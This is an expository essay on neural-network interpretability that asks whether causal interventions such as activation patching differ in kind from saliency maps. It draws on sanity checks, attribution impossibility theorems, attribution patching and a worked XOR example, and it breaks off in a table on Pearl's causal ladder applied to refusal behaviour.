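# Whether causal intervention methods differ in kind from saliency explanations

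## Saliency maps, causal interventions and the argument that they differ in kind

Interpretability research tries to explain how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and an automated training process sets the numbers (the weights) that govern each step. Engineers can read every weight and still not know why the network classifies one photograph as a heron and the next as a crane. In the 2010s, the usual tool for explaining image classifiers was the saliency map, or feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. Many of these maps looked persuasive, but some turned out to depend very little on the network they were supposed to explain.

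Mechanistic interpretability, a later research programme, studies the inside of the network. In its typical experiment, a causal intervention, researchers set a variable in the network to a chosen value, let the rest of the computation run, and measure what changes. Defenders of the programme hold that its explanations differ in kind from saliency maps because they rest on causes, apply beyond single inputs and can be refuted by tests. Sceptics reply that the programme repeats the old mistake deeper in the network. To settle this dispute, we need to know exactly what went wrong with saliency maps, since a method that differs in kind must at least avoid that mistake.

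### How to read a saliency map

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a classifier gives to class $c$ on input $x$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. The gradient saliency map is the list of partial derivatives

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

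Each entry in a gradient saliency map is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone changed slightly. Plotting software usually takes absolute values and shows the large ones as bright. The formula gives only these local rates of change, so a viewer who sees bright pixels on a bird goes beyond it in concluding that the network recognised the bird by its shape and plumage and ignored the branch behind it.

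For a linear function the map is as good as an explanation can be. If $f(x) = 3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the gradient is $(3, -0.5)$ at every input, and those two numbers are the whole function. Networks are not linear, and there the gradient can mislead. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. A small change in $x$ leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero, yet bringing $x$ down to 0 would bring the output down to 0 as well. Researchers call this saturation, and several variants of the saliency map exist to get round it. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often an all-black image, to the actual input:

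$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$, the full difference between the output and the baseline output. SHAP attributions, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, also add up to the total. Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by setting negative entries to zero as the gradient passes back through the network's units, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM takes the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer, so its map is coarser.

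### Why the maps lost trust

People tended to choose among the many variants by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested that habit. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They took trained networks, including Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and replaced the weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down block by block until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals using rank correlations and two measures of image similarity. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

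Plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, hardly changed, and its picture of the bird was about the same for the random network as for the trained one. Integrated Gradients fell in between, and its result shows how judging maps by eye can mislead. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with the signs removed, as they are in many plots, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

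In a companion experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so that they bore no relation to the images, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant to the network's answer. The researchers compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, which is software that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network or training, and its output looks much like a Guided Backpropagation map.

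A method that gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network fails these randomisation tests and is useless for debugging the trained one, but a method that passes may still be wrong about what the network does. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the images, which makes a failure somewhat weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. When each image held two objects and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. One plausible explanation is that when an image has a single central object, the test cannot distinguish a map that reflects the network from one that reflects only the image, since both will highlight the object.

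Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) criticized saliency maps on different grounds in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They examined whether someone can determine from the attribution alone how a model's output would behave if one feature changed near the present input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital may want to know whether its X-ray classifier depends on a watermark.

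The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

It is linear if, for a model that merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Now let a user choose any two ways the model might behave near $x$, for instance rising or falling in feature $j$, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance when the second is. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

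$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality. No rule for reading the scores does better, provided the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary networks does.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. One model is $f_a(x) = x$. The other, $f_b$, equals $1.5x$ up to $x = 0.8$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ from the input raises $f_a$ and lowers $f_b$. The general proof constructs such pairs for any score and any two local behaviours, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features. A score of zero is no more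 reliable than a positive one as a guide to local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies that the scores do not justify this conclusion.

A worst-case result may not hold for typical trained networks, so the paper also tests ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, comparing attributions with the measured effect of slightly changing each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at choosing which way to move a feature and at identifying features the network ignored. The paper also proves that the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time for one-variable functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline.

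*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem as the unsurprising result that a linear summary cannot capture a highly complex model, and offers a rival theorem in which a single group of correlated features is enough to make attribution fail. The rival theorem is useful, but the description of the first is unfair because $f_b$ above is simple, with only two straight pieces. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that several models perform about equally well but rely on different features.

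Much of this criticism does not apply to the plain gradient. It passed the randomisation test, and it distinguishes $f_a$ from $f_b$, since its values there are $+1$ and $-1$. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that it always detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. But when they asked about larger changes on their image data, gradients did no better than guessing either. The failure that discredited saliency maps is therefore more specific than a general failure of the method. People accepted explanations because they looked right, even when the explanations did not depend on the trained network or did not bear on the question being asked.

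### Interventions inside the network

Activation patching is the standard intervention on language models, networks that predict the next word of a text. It replaces an internal activation, one of the intermediate values the network computes, with the value from another input. Take two prompts that differ in one word:

- The capital of France is
- The capital of Italy is

For each prompt, the network assigns a score to every possible next word. Let $D$ be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome".

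1. Run the network on the France prompt and store its activations at every layer and every word position. Suppose $D_{\text{France}} = 4$.
2. Run it on the Italy prompt. Suppose $D_{\text{Italy}} = -4$, a clear preference for "Rome".
3. Run the Italy prompt again. At one chosen place, say layer 10 at the position of the word "Italy", overwrite the activation with the one stored from the France prompt. Change nothing else, and let all later layers compute as usual.
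4. Read off the new difference, $D_{\text{patched}}$. Suppose it is 2.
5. Express the result as a share of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Italy}}}{D_{\text{France}} - D_{\text{Italy}}} = \frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.75.$$

6. Repeat for other layers and positions.

A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a value of 1 means it turned the Italy run into a France run as far as these two answers go. (The numbers here are invented.) Two of the results are known in advance. Patching the whole activation at the country's position before the first layer must give 1, because the prompts differ only in the country. Patching it at the last position after the final layer must also give 1, because the model computes the scores directly from that activation. The other results are the informative ones. If the effect is strong at the country's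 position up to layer 12 and strong at the last position from layer 15, a researcher infers that something about the country moved from one position to the other in the layers between, and looks for the component that moved it.

The experiment shows that putting this activation in that place changes the output, but not what the activation represents. After step 6, it could still represent "France", "the capital is Paris" or "favour the word Paris", and further prompts are needed to distinguish between them.

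Another intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Researchers use both techniques to find circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that are said to carry out a particular behaviour. Induction heads, a much-cited part of one circuit, help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding the earlier "A" and attending to what came after it.

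Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for better units with a sparse autoencoder. This second, smaller network learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction in activation space. A person or another language model then inspects the inputs on which a feature is active and labels it with a short description, such as "French places". Some researchers go further and study a replacement model instead of the network. This is a more readable model trained to imitate the network or part of it.

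### The case for a difference in kind

The contrast with saliency maps is older than most of these techniques, and it was one reason for the term "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah, who led early work on circuits at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, coined the term, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reproduces two social media posts from 2024 in which he explained why. "I introduced the term to distinguish the work I was doing on circuits", he wrote in one, from other work of about 2018, "notably saliency maps". In the other, he recalled a walk with a senior colleague at Google Brain who was so put off by saliency maps that he or she declared "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would persuade such people to take a second look.

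*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the article that launched the circuits programme, gave a reason why causal interventions should differ in kind from saliency maps. It proposed studying small subgraphs of a network instead of the whole, and described claims about these circuits as "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights are edited. For a small enough circuit, the claim becomes a matter of mathematics. The promise that claims can be tested this way directly answers the complaint against saliency maps, which people could admire without having to predict anything.

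Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the contrast into a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and sampling rules. An ontic explanation refers to entities that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions that help a person predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, which rules out correlations, general laws and statements of purpose such as "the heart is there to pump blood". According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an explanation is falsifiable if it yields testable predictions.

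The definition rests on an argument by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that a network which generalises to new inputs already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps it computes. An account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer. Matching outputs is not enough, because two programs may both sort a list correctly, one by merging and the other by swapping neighbours, and a description of the first is a false account of the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a standard for saying that an activation represents a property, which relies mostly on interventions. The activation must carry information about the property, removing that information must harm the network's performance, and patching the information in from another input must make the network process its current input as if it had the property.

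A gradient map clearly meets the model-level condition, and arguably the ontic condition too, since the derivative is a fact about the network. It fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it connects the input to the output and leaves out everything between them. Whether it meets the last of the four conditions, falsifiability, depends on what its user claims based on the map.

The third condition is therefore the main one that excludes saliency maps, but it also excludes a single patching result, such as the 0.75 above, because one result is not a continuous chain. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a strict end-to-end requirement would exclude most early mechanistic work. Induction heads would not qualify without a further account of how the network identifies the repeating pattern and then produces the "B". Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a kind of explanation that researchers can seek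 with intervention methods, but the definition cannot guarantee that a given experiment will provide one.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers of science Kästner and Crook (2024) emphasize generality. They argue that explainable AI has followed a divide-and-conquer strategy, using one method to answer one question in one context, and that the answers never add up to an understanding of how a system works. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If a paper label reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map could correctly highlight the label, but this would not explain why the writing overrides the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes the error easy to explain and possible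 to predict for untested labels and objects.

Their main case is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah's group analysed. The circuit spans the first five convolutional layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers grouped neurons by what they respond to, traced the weights between the groups, and gave a short account of the circuit: simple edge filters feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine to detect curves. They then tried to refute this account by testing whether the neurons respond only to a fixed set of curved objects rather than to curves in general. Synthetic images that varied fill and colour gave evidence against this. Finally, one of the researchers followed the account to set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the trained neurons.

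Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that the hypothesis fits the data and would very probably have fit worse if it were false. The claim seems fair for this circuit. A wrong description would be very unlikely to produce a working detector, although the two networks could still arrive at similar responses in different ways. Nothing in the saliency literature of the time resembles this reconstruction. But it covers only one circuit in the early layers of an image classifier, and it depended more on patient work than on a method that routinely produces such results.

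Kästner and Crook concede that what distinguishes mechanistic interpretability is the systematic and coordinated way it applies its methods, not the methods themselves. They expect its practitioners to keep using traditional explanation techniques as tools. If they are right, there may be a difference in kind between the two styles of research but none between a patching score and a gradient taken on their own.

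Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw the line elsewhere, by analogy with psychology. They compare saliency maps to behaviourism, which related stimuli to responses, and the study of internal representations and algorithms to the cognitive science that succeeded it. They too call the approaches complementary. One of their examples, Class Activation Mapping, is a saliency method that uses the activations of internal neurons to find the relevant parts of an image, so looking inside the network cannot be what distinguishes the two approaches.

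### The sceptics' charge

Saphra and Wiegreffe give a history of the word "mechanistic" that casts doubt on it as a label. They distinguish four uses. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One covers work by people from a particular community, and the other, the loosest of the four, covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

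The term's meaning shifted from the first sense to the last in about four years. When Olah coined it, machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency, so studying circuits was a real departure. In 2021 the group turned to language models and entered a field that had never depended on saliency. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying neurons, attention patterns and internal representations since about 2016, in some cases with causal interventions. Activation patching is an example of the overlap. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited, which used patching to edit a model's factual associations.

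On this account, the newcomers brought a culture of concern about catastrophic risk from AI and a preference for blogs and forums over journals. They soon brought a good deal of money and student interest too. Established researchers then adopted the label. One of them, Jacob Andreas, remarked that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that current mechanistic work rarely mentions causality. They also report that it again uses gradient-based attribution, a form of the saliency that the label was meant to exclude, as a fast approximation to patching.

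None of this refutes a causal experiment. A method may be sound whatever its practitioners call themselves, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community with fresh energy and with results such as induction heads. Their history shows only that the label "mechanistic" doesn't establish a method's merit. A paper may use the word without having intervened on anything. For example, training a sparse autoencoder involves no intervention, and its features need separate, resource-intensive causal checks. Language researchers had already faced a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that read a property such as part of speech off a network's activations. Many probes appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, which repeats Adebayo's result in another field.

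Sceptics argue that saliency maps failed because people drew conclusions about the network from a computed quantity when the picture looked right. Mechanistic work involves several similar steps. Researchers choose which components make up the circuit, train a dictionary of features and accept them as the ones the network itself uses, or read a few dozen examples and label a feature "French places". If nobody tests those steps, the published explanation may be wrong even when the intervention at the centre of the study is sound.

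In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that the field seeks mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, parts whose organised causal interactions produce a phenomenon. But they reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. They also find the opposition between mechanism and behaviour misleading, because an internal component has a function only through its effects on what the whole system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede some of this. They hold that an explanation is always relative to the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and they point out that a sparse autoencoder is built on the assumption that features are linear and seldom active. This concession does not refute their case, because an explanation can be relative to a purpose and still be true, but it does mean that "matches the network" needs a stated standard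 before anybody can test it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody in this debate sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the defenders' writings, it has four stated premises.

1. Interventions measure causes of a network's output, and saliency maps do not.
2. Interventions describe mechanisms that hold across inputs, whereas a saliency map concerns one input.
3. Claims that rest on interventions can fail a test.
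4. Passing the test rules out convincing explanations that do not reflect the network.

Defenders conclude from these four premises that intervention-based explanations are safe from the failure that discredited saliency maps. The conclusion follows only with a fifth premise, which usually goes unstated.

5. The tests cover the replacement models and labels in which researchers report their results.

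The first premise may be the weakest, though it looks the safest, because a derivative also measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Patching makes a larger change in a different place. Whether only patching is causal, or both methods are causal measurements of different things, depends on what "causal" means, and defenders of the argument seldom define it.

The second premise makes it easy to confuse what a method aims to show with what it has shown. The patching experiment above used a single pair of prompts, so its result covers only France and Italy in that sentence. A claim about capitals in general would need tests on many more countries and phrasings. Kästner and Crook call the explanations they want holistic, meaning that they capture the whole functional organisation of a network, and they note that existing methods described as global, such as plots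 of a feature's average effect, fall far short of this.

Premises 3 and 4 are often conflated under the word "falsifiable", but they differ in an important way. Suppose a researcher claims that a component looks up capital cities, and predicts that ablating it will make "Paris" less likely after the France prompt. The claim satisfies premise 3 because the prediction could fail. But the prediction would also come true if the component merely favoured French words, or kept the later layers' inputs in their normal range. A test that most false hypotheses would pass gives little support to the one being tested. Premise 4 requires a severe test in Mayo's sense, and the hand-built curve detector comes closer to that than a single ablation does. A randomisation test also bears on premise 4, because a causal method that returned equally tidy circuits from untrained networks would fail that test,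 as Guided Backpropagation did.

The fifth premise concerns the gap between what an experiment manipulates and what the paper claims. The patch changed a vector of numbers, but the paper claims that "the model retrieves the country's capital", perhaps on the evidence of features from a replacement model and labels written by another language model. An intervention on the replacement model tests only that model, so researchers must also show that the result carries over to the original network. To justify the wording of the claim, they must show that the feature behaves as its label predicts on inputs the labeller never saw.

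Intervention methods differ in kind from saliency methods only if some property meets three requirements: all intervention methods have it, saliency methods lack it, and it prevents the known failure in which people accept a convincing explanation that does not reflect the network. If only some intervention methods have the property, it marks off some good studies rather than a family of methods. If saliency methods have it too, there is no contrast. The plain gradient is the most important saliency method to check, because it passed the randomisation test. A property that separates patching only from Guided Backpropagation would separate good methods from bad ones, a distinction that also exists within each family. The third requirement rules out differences between patching and gradients, such as how much compute they need, that have no bearing on whether to believe the result.

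A difference in kind requires a property that every causal intervention has, that saliency maps lack, and that prevents false explanations. Neither obvious candidate meets all three requirements. Every intervention sets a variable inside the computation and runs the rest, which a gradient map does not do, but a researcher can overwrite an activation and still give a false explanation of what happened. Surviving a severe test does prevent this failure, but many intervention studies include no such test, and a researcher can test a saliency map just as severely by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the map implies.

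## Whether saliency maps are already causal measurements

Under Premise 1, interventions measure causes of a network's output and saliency maps do not. But the definition of a causal intervention does not require the variable a researcher sets to be deep inside the network. The pixels of an image are also variables, and anyone who can run the network can set them.

Let $do(x_j := v)$ mean that a researcher overwrites pixel $j$ with the value $v$ and leaves the other pixels alone. The gradient map's entry for that pixel is

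$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{S_c(x \mid do(x_j := x_j + \varepsilon)) - S_c(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is the effect of a very small intervention, per unit of change. Software obtains all the entries in one backward pass instead of nudging the pixels one at a time, but the numbers are the same. Occlusion, another saliency method, uses a full-sized intervention: cover a patch of the image with grey, run the network again, and record how far the score falls. If the patch were a group of neurons and the grey were their average activation, researchers would call this ablation.

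A gradient map measures the causal effect of each input on a network's output, because it is the slope of the function that produces that output, with every other input held fixed. This rules out a hidden common cause, which can produce a slope in observational data without any causal effect. In health records, for example, yellow fingers are correlated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers would not prevent cancer. However, a gradient map only measures effects on the network's output. If a diagnostic model has a steep gradient for blood pressure, blood pressure affects the model's score but may have no effect on the disease.

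In *Causal Abstraction*, a formal theory of mechanistic interpretability, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant that gradient-based attributions measure causal properties when they satisfy some basic axioms. This condition matters because Guided Backpropagation discards negative entries during the backward pass, so its values are no longer derivatives of the score and need not match the effect of any intervention. Premise 1 is therefore true of Guided Backpropagation, which did worst in the randomisation tests, but false of plain gradients and occlusion.

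### The saliency formula inside the network

Activation patching has the same form with a different variable. In the France and Italy example, let $a$ be the activation at layer 10 at the country's position. The effect of the patch on $D$, the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", was

$$I(a) = D(\text{Italy} \mid do(a := a_{\text{France}})) - D(\text{Italy}) = 2 - (-4) = 6.$$

Each such number costs one run of the network, and a large model has a great many activations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once with gradients:

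$$\hat{I}(a) = (a_{\text{France}} - a_{\text{Italy}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{Italy}}}.$$

The first factor lists how much each entry of the activation differs between the two runs. The second lists how fast $D$ changes with each entry in the Italy run. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives the effect the patch would have if the rest of the network were linear. The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many activations are scored. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold for scoring every attention head (a component that moves information between word positions) at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

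Now let $a$ be the pixels of an image, and let an all-black image $\bar{x}$ take the place of the France prompt. The estimate becomes

$$(\bar{x} - x)^\top \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

If black is coded as zero, the terms of this sum, with their signs reversed, form a standard saliency map called Gradient × Input. Attribution patching computes the same map for internal activations, using a second prompt in place of the black image.

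GradCAM had already applied a version of the formula inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) describes GradCAM as averaging the gradient over each channel of that layer and multiplying the average by the channel's activations. The product roughly estimates the channel's contribution to the output, and so how much setting the channel to zero would reduce the output.

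Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to score the connections in a network and prune the least important ones. This beat the existing automated methods, which relied on activation patching. A saliency formula can therefore produce a circuit, the most characteristic product of mechanistic interpretability. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the gradient score only as a filter, then checking the highest-ranked components with real patches. That is good advice, and readers of a circuit paper should find out whether the researchers followed it.

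### Where small and full-sized interventions disagree

A gradient is exact for very small changes to an input but can be badly wrong about large ones. For example, $\min(x, 1)$ is saturated at $x = 2$, so its gradient there is zero, which suggests that $x$ has no effect. But ablating $x$ by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The saturation that affects image saliency also occurs in language models. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with real patches in Pythia-12B and found that attribution patching ranked many important components far too low. A large share of these were queries and keys, the vectors whose match sets the attention weight between two positions. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1 and levels off near both ends. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after the patch and using the gradient only for the steps that follow.

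They also identify a different kind of error, which occurs when two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, only a tenth of the true effect.

The accuracy of gradient estimates varies with the model and the part of it under study. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with the effects of real patches across 100 pairs of prompts. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large (the layers that process each word position separately), the correlation was 0.006, no better than random numbers would give.

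Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took their repair from the saliency literature. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it backward among the units of each layer according to fixed rules. Some rules treat certain quantities as constants, such as the attention weights or the divisor that keeps activations to a standard scale. The repair keeps the activation difference in Nanda's formula but replaces the gradient with the coefficients these rules produce, and it raised the correlation to 0.956. The new coefficient no longer gives the exact effect of even a tiny intervention, yet it predicts the effects of large ones far better, which is odd if the two families are opposed. It can be justified only by running real patches and checking that they agree with it.

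Full-sized interventions can also miss effects when they change one component at a time. Let $y = \min(1, a + b)$ with $a = b = 1$. The sum is 2, so both gradients are 0. Setting only $a$ or only $b$ to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so $y$ doesn't change. Setting both to 0 lowers $y$ by 1. A researcher who ablates components one at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters, as they would from the gradients.

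Nanda illustrates this with logic gates. If a network computes "A or B" and both are true, removing either one changes nothing, but restoring one in a run where both are false changes the output. If it computes "A and B", removing either one when both are true changes the output, but restoring only one when both are false does nothing. The starting point therefore determines what a patch can reveal. The same is true of the gradient, which in the example above is 1 for each variable at $a = b = 0$. Large networks contain redundancy like that in "A or B", which matters most when someone claims to have found the only circuit for a behaviour.

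Integrated Gradients does assign credit to both variables. Along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the slope with respect to $a$ is 1 until the sum reaches the cap of 1 halfway along and 0 after that, so $a$ scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does $b$. But no single intervention has an effect of 0.5 here. Setting $a$ to 0 changes $y$ by 0 when $b$ is 1 and by 1 when $b$ is 0, and the score is the average of the two. The function $y = (a + b)/2$ also gives each variable 0.5, but there each ablation lowers $y$ by 0.5. The attribution therefore shows that both variables are involved, but not whether one can stand in for the other. Ablating one variable at a time tests whether the other can stand in for it but doesn't show that both are involved, so establishing both facts also requires ablating them together.

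The two kinds of measurement can even give exactly the same result. Geiger and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients is complete for an internal layer too. If the Italy activation is the baseline, the France activation is the endpoint, and the rest of the Italy run is left as it was, the scores of the activation's entries add up to 6, the effect of the patch. There is no practical reason to compute a patch's effect this way, since the integral takes many runs and the patch takes one. But premise 1 cannot be right if a saliency method returns the same number as the intervention.

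### Two networks that compute XOR

The best case for a real difference starts from two networks that no experiment on inputs can tell apart. XOR is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network computes it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", the other as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Simple arithmetic can stand in for the logic, so that both networks accept any numbers as inputs:

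| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | $\max(a, b)$, for "A or B" | $\max(a - b, 0)$, for "A and not B" |
| Second hidden unit | $\min(a, b)$, for "A and B" | $\max(b - a, 0)$, for "B and not A" |
| Output | first unit minus second | first unit plus second |
| Output on input (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First unit's value on input (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Output on (1, 0) after patching in that value | 1 | 0 |

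Both networks output $|a - b|$ for every pair of numbers. Their gradients therefore agree wherever they exist, and so do all occlusions, Integrated Gradients scores and SHAP values. A researcher could set the inputs to every possible combination and never learn which network was in the box. A single patch settles it. On input (0, 1) the first network's first unit is 1, which is also its value on (1, 0), so moving it across changes nothing. The second network's first unit is 0 on (0, 1), and moving that 0 into the run on (1, 0) removes the only thing that held the output at 1. (With a trained network the task is harder, because nobody knows in advance which units stand for which step.)

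The literature on attribution methods considers it a virtue for attributions not to depend on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive identical attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it uses only gradients of the function as a whole. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds that the scores might otherwise carry information about the network's architecture. It lists SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and SHAP as methods that satisfy the axiom, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as methods that do not.

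Whether the axiom is sensible depends on the question. If two loan models agree on every possible application, an applicant who asks which facts counted against her should get the same answer from both. But a researcher who asks how one of the models reached its decision needs information about its internal computation, which the axiom excludes.

A method can violate implementation invariance without showing anything about how the network works. The function $f(x) = x$ can also be written as $\max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$, and the true gradient at $x = -1$ is 1 in both forms. Guided Backpropagation gives 1 for the first form but 0 for the second, because a negative weight in the second form makes the backward signal negative and the method sets negative signals to zero. The XOR patch also gives different results for two equivalent networks, but that difference is the effect of setting a particular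 hidden unit.

Attribution patching, which uses gradients, also distinguishes the two networks. In the first, the hidden unit's value differs by $1 - 1 = 0$ between the runs, so the estimated effect is 0. In the second, it differs by $0 - 1 = -1$ and the gradient of the output with respect to that unit is 1, so the estimated effect is $-1$. Both estimates are exact. The networks differ at the hidden unit, where a gradient measures the effect as well as a patch does. Saliency methods can also be applied inside the network. GradCAM works on an internal layer, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends Integrated Gradients to internal neurons. The remaining contrast is between methods that treat the network as a single function from input to output and methods that examine the steps in between.

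Geiger and colleagues make the same distinction. Their abstract lists activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders among the methods they unite under causal abstraction, but not attribution methods. Causal abstraction is the relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm and on a network have matching effects. The body of the paper does include some attribution methods, such as LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input and is judged by how closely the two models' outputs agree there. Geiger and colleagues show that this measure is a special case of their own measure of approximate abstraction, with a causal model of only two variables, an input and an output. They consider this agreement causal, since feeding a model an input is an intervention, but add that LIME doesn't reveal the structure between the two variables; the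 two XOR networks, for example, have the same two-variable model.

### What each kind of causal evidence supports

Another way to defend premise 1 would be to show that patching supports a stronger type of causal claim. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and evidence from one rung is not enough to answer a question on the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability in *Position*, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

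| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
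| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced one in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

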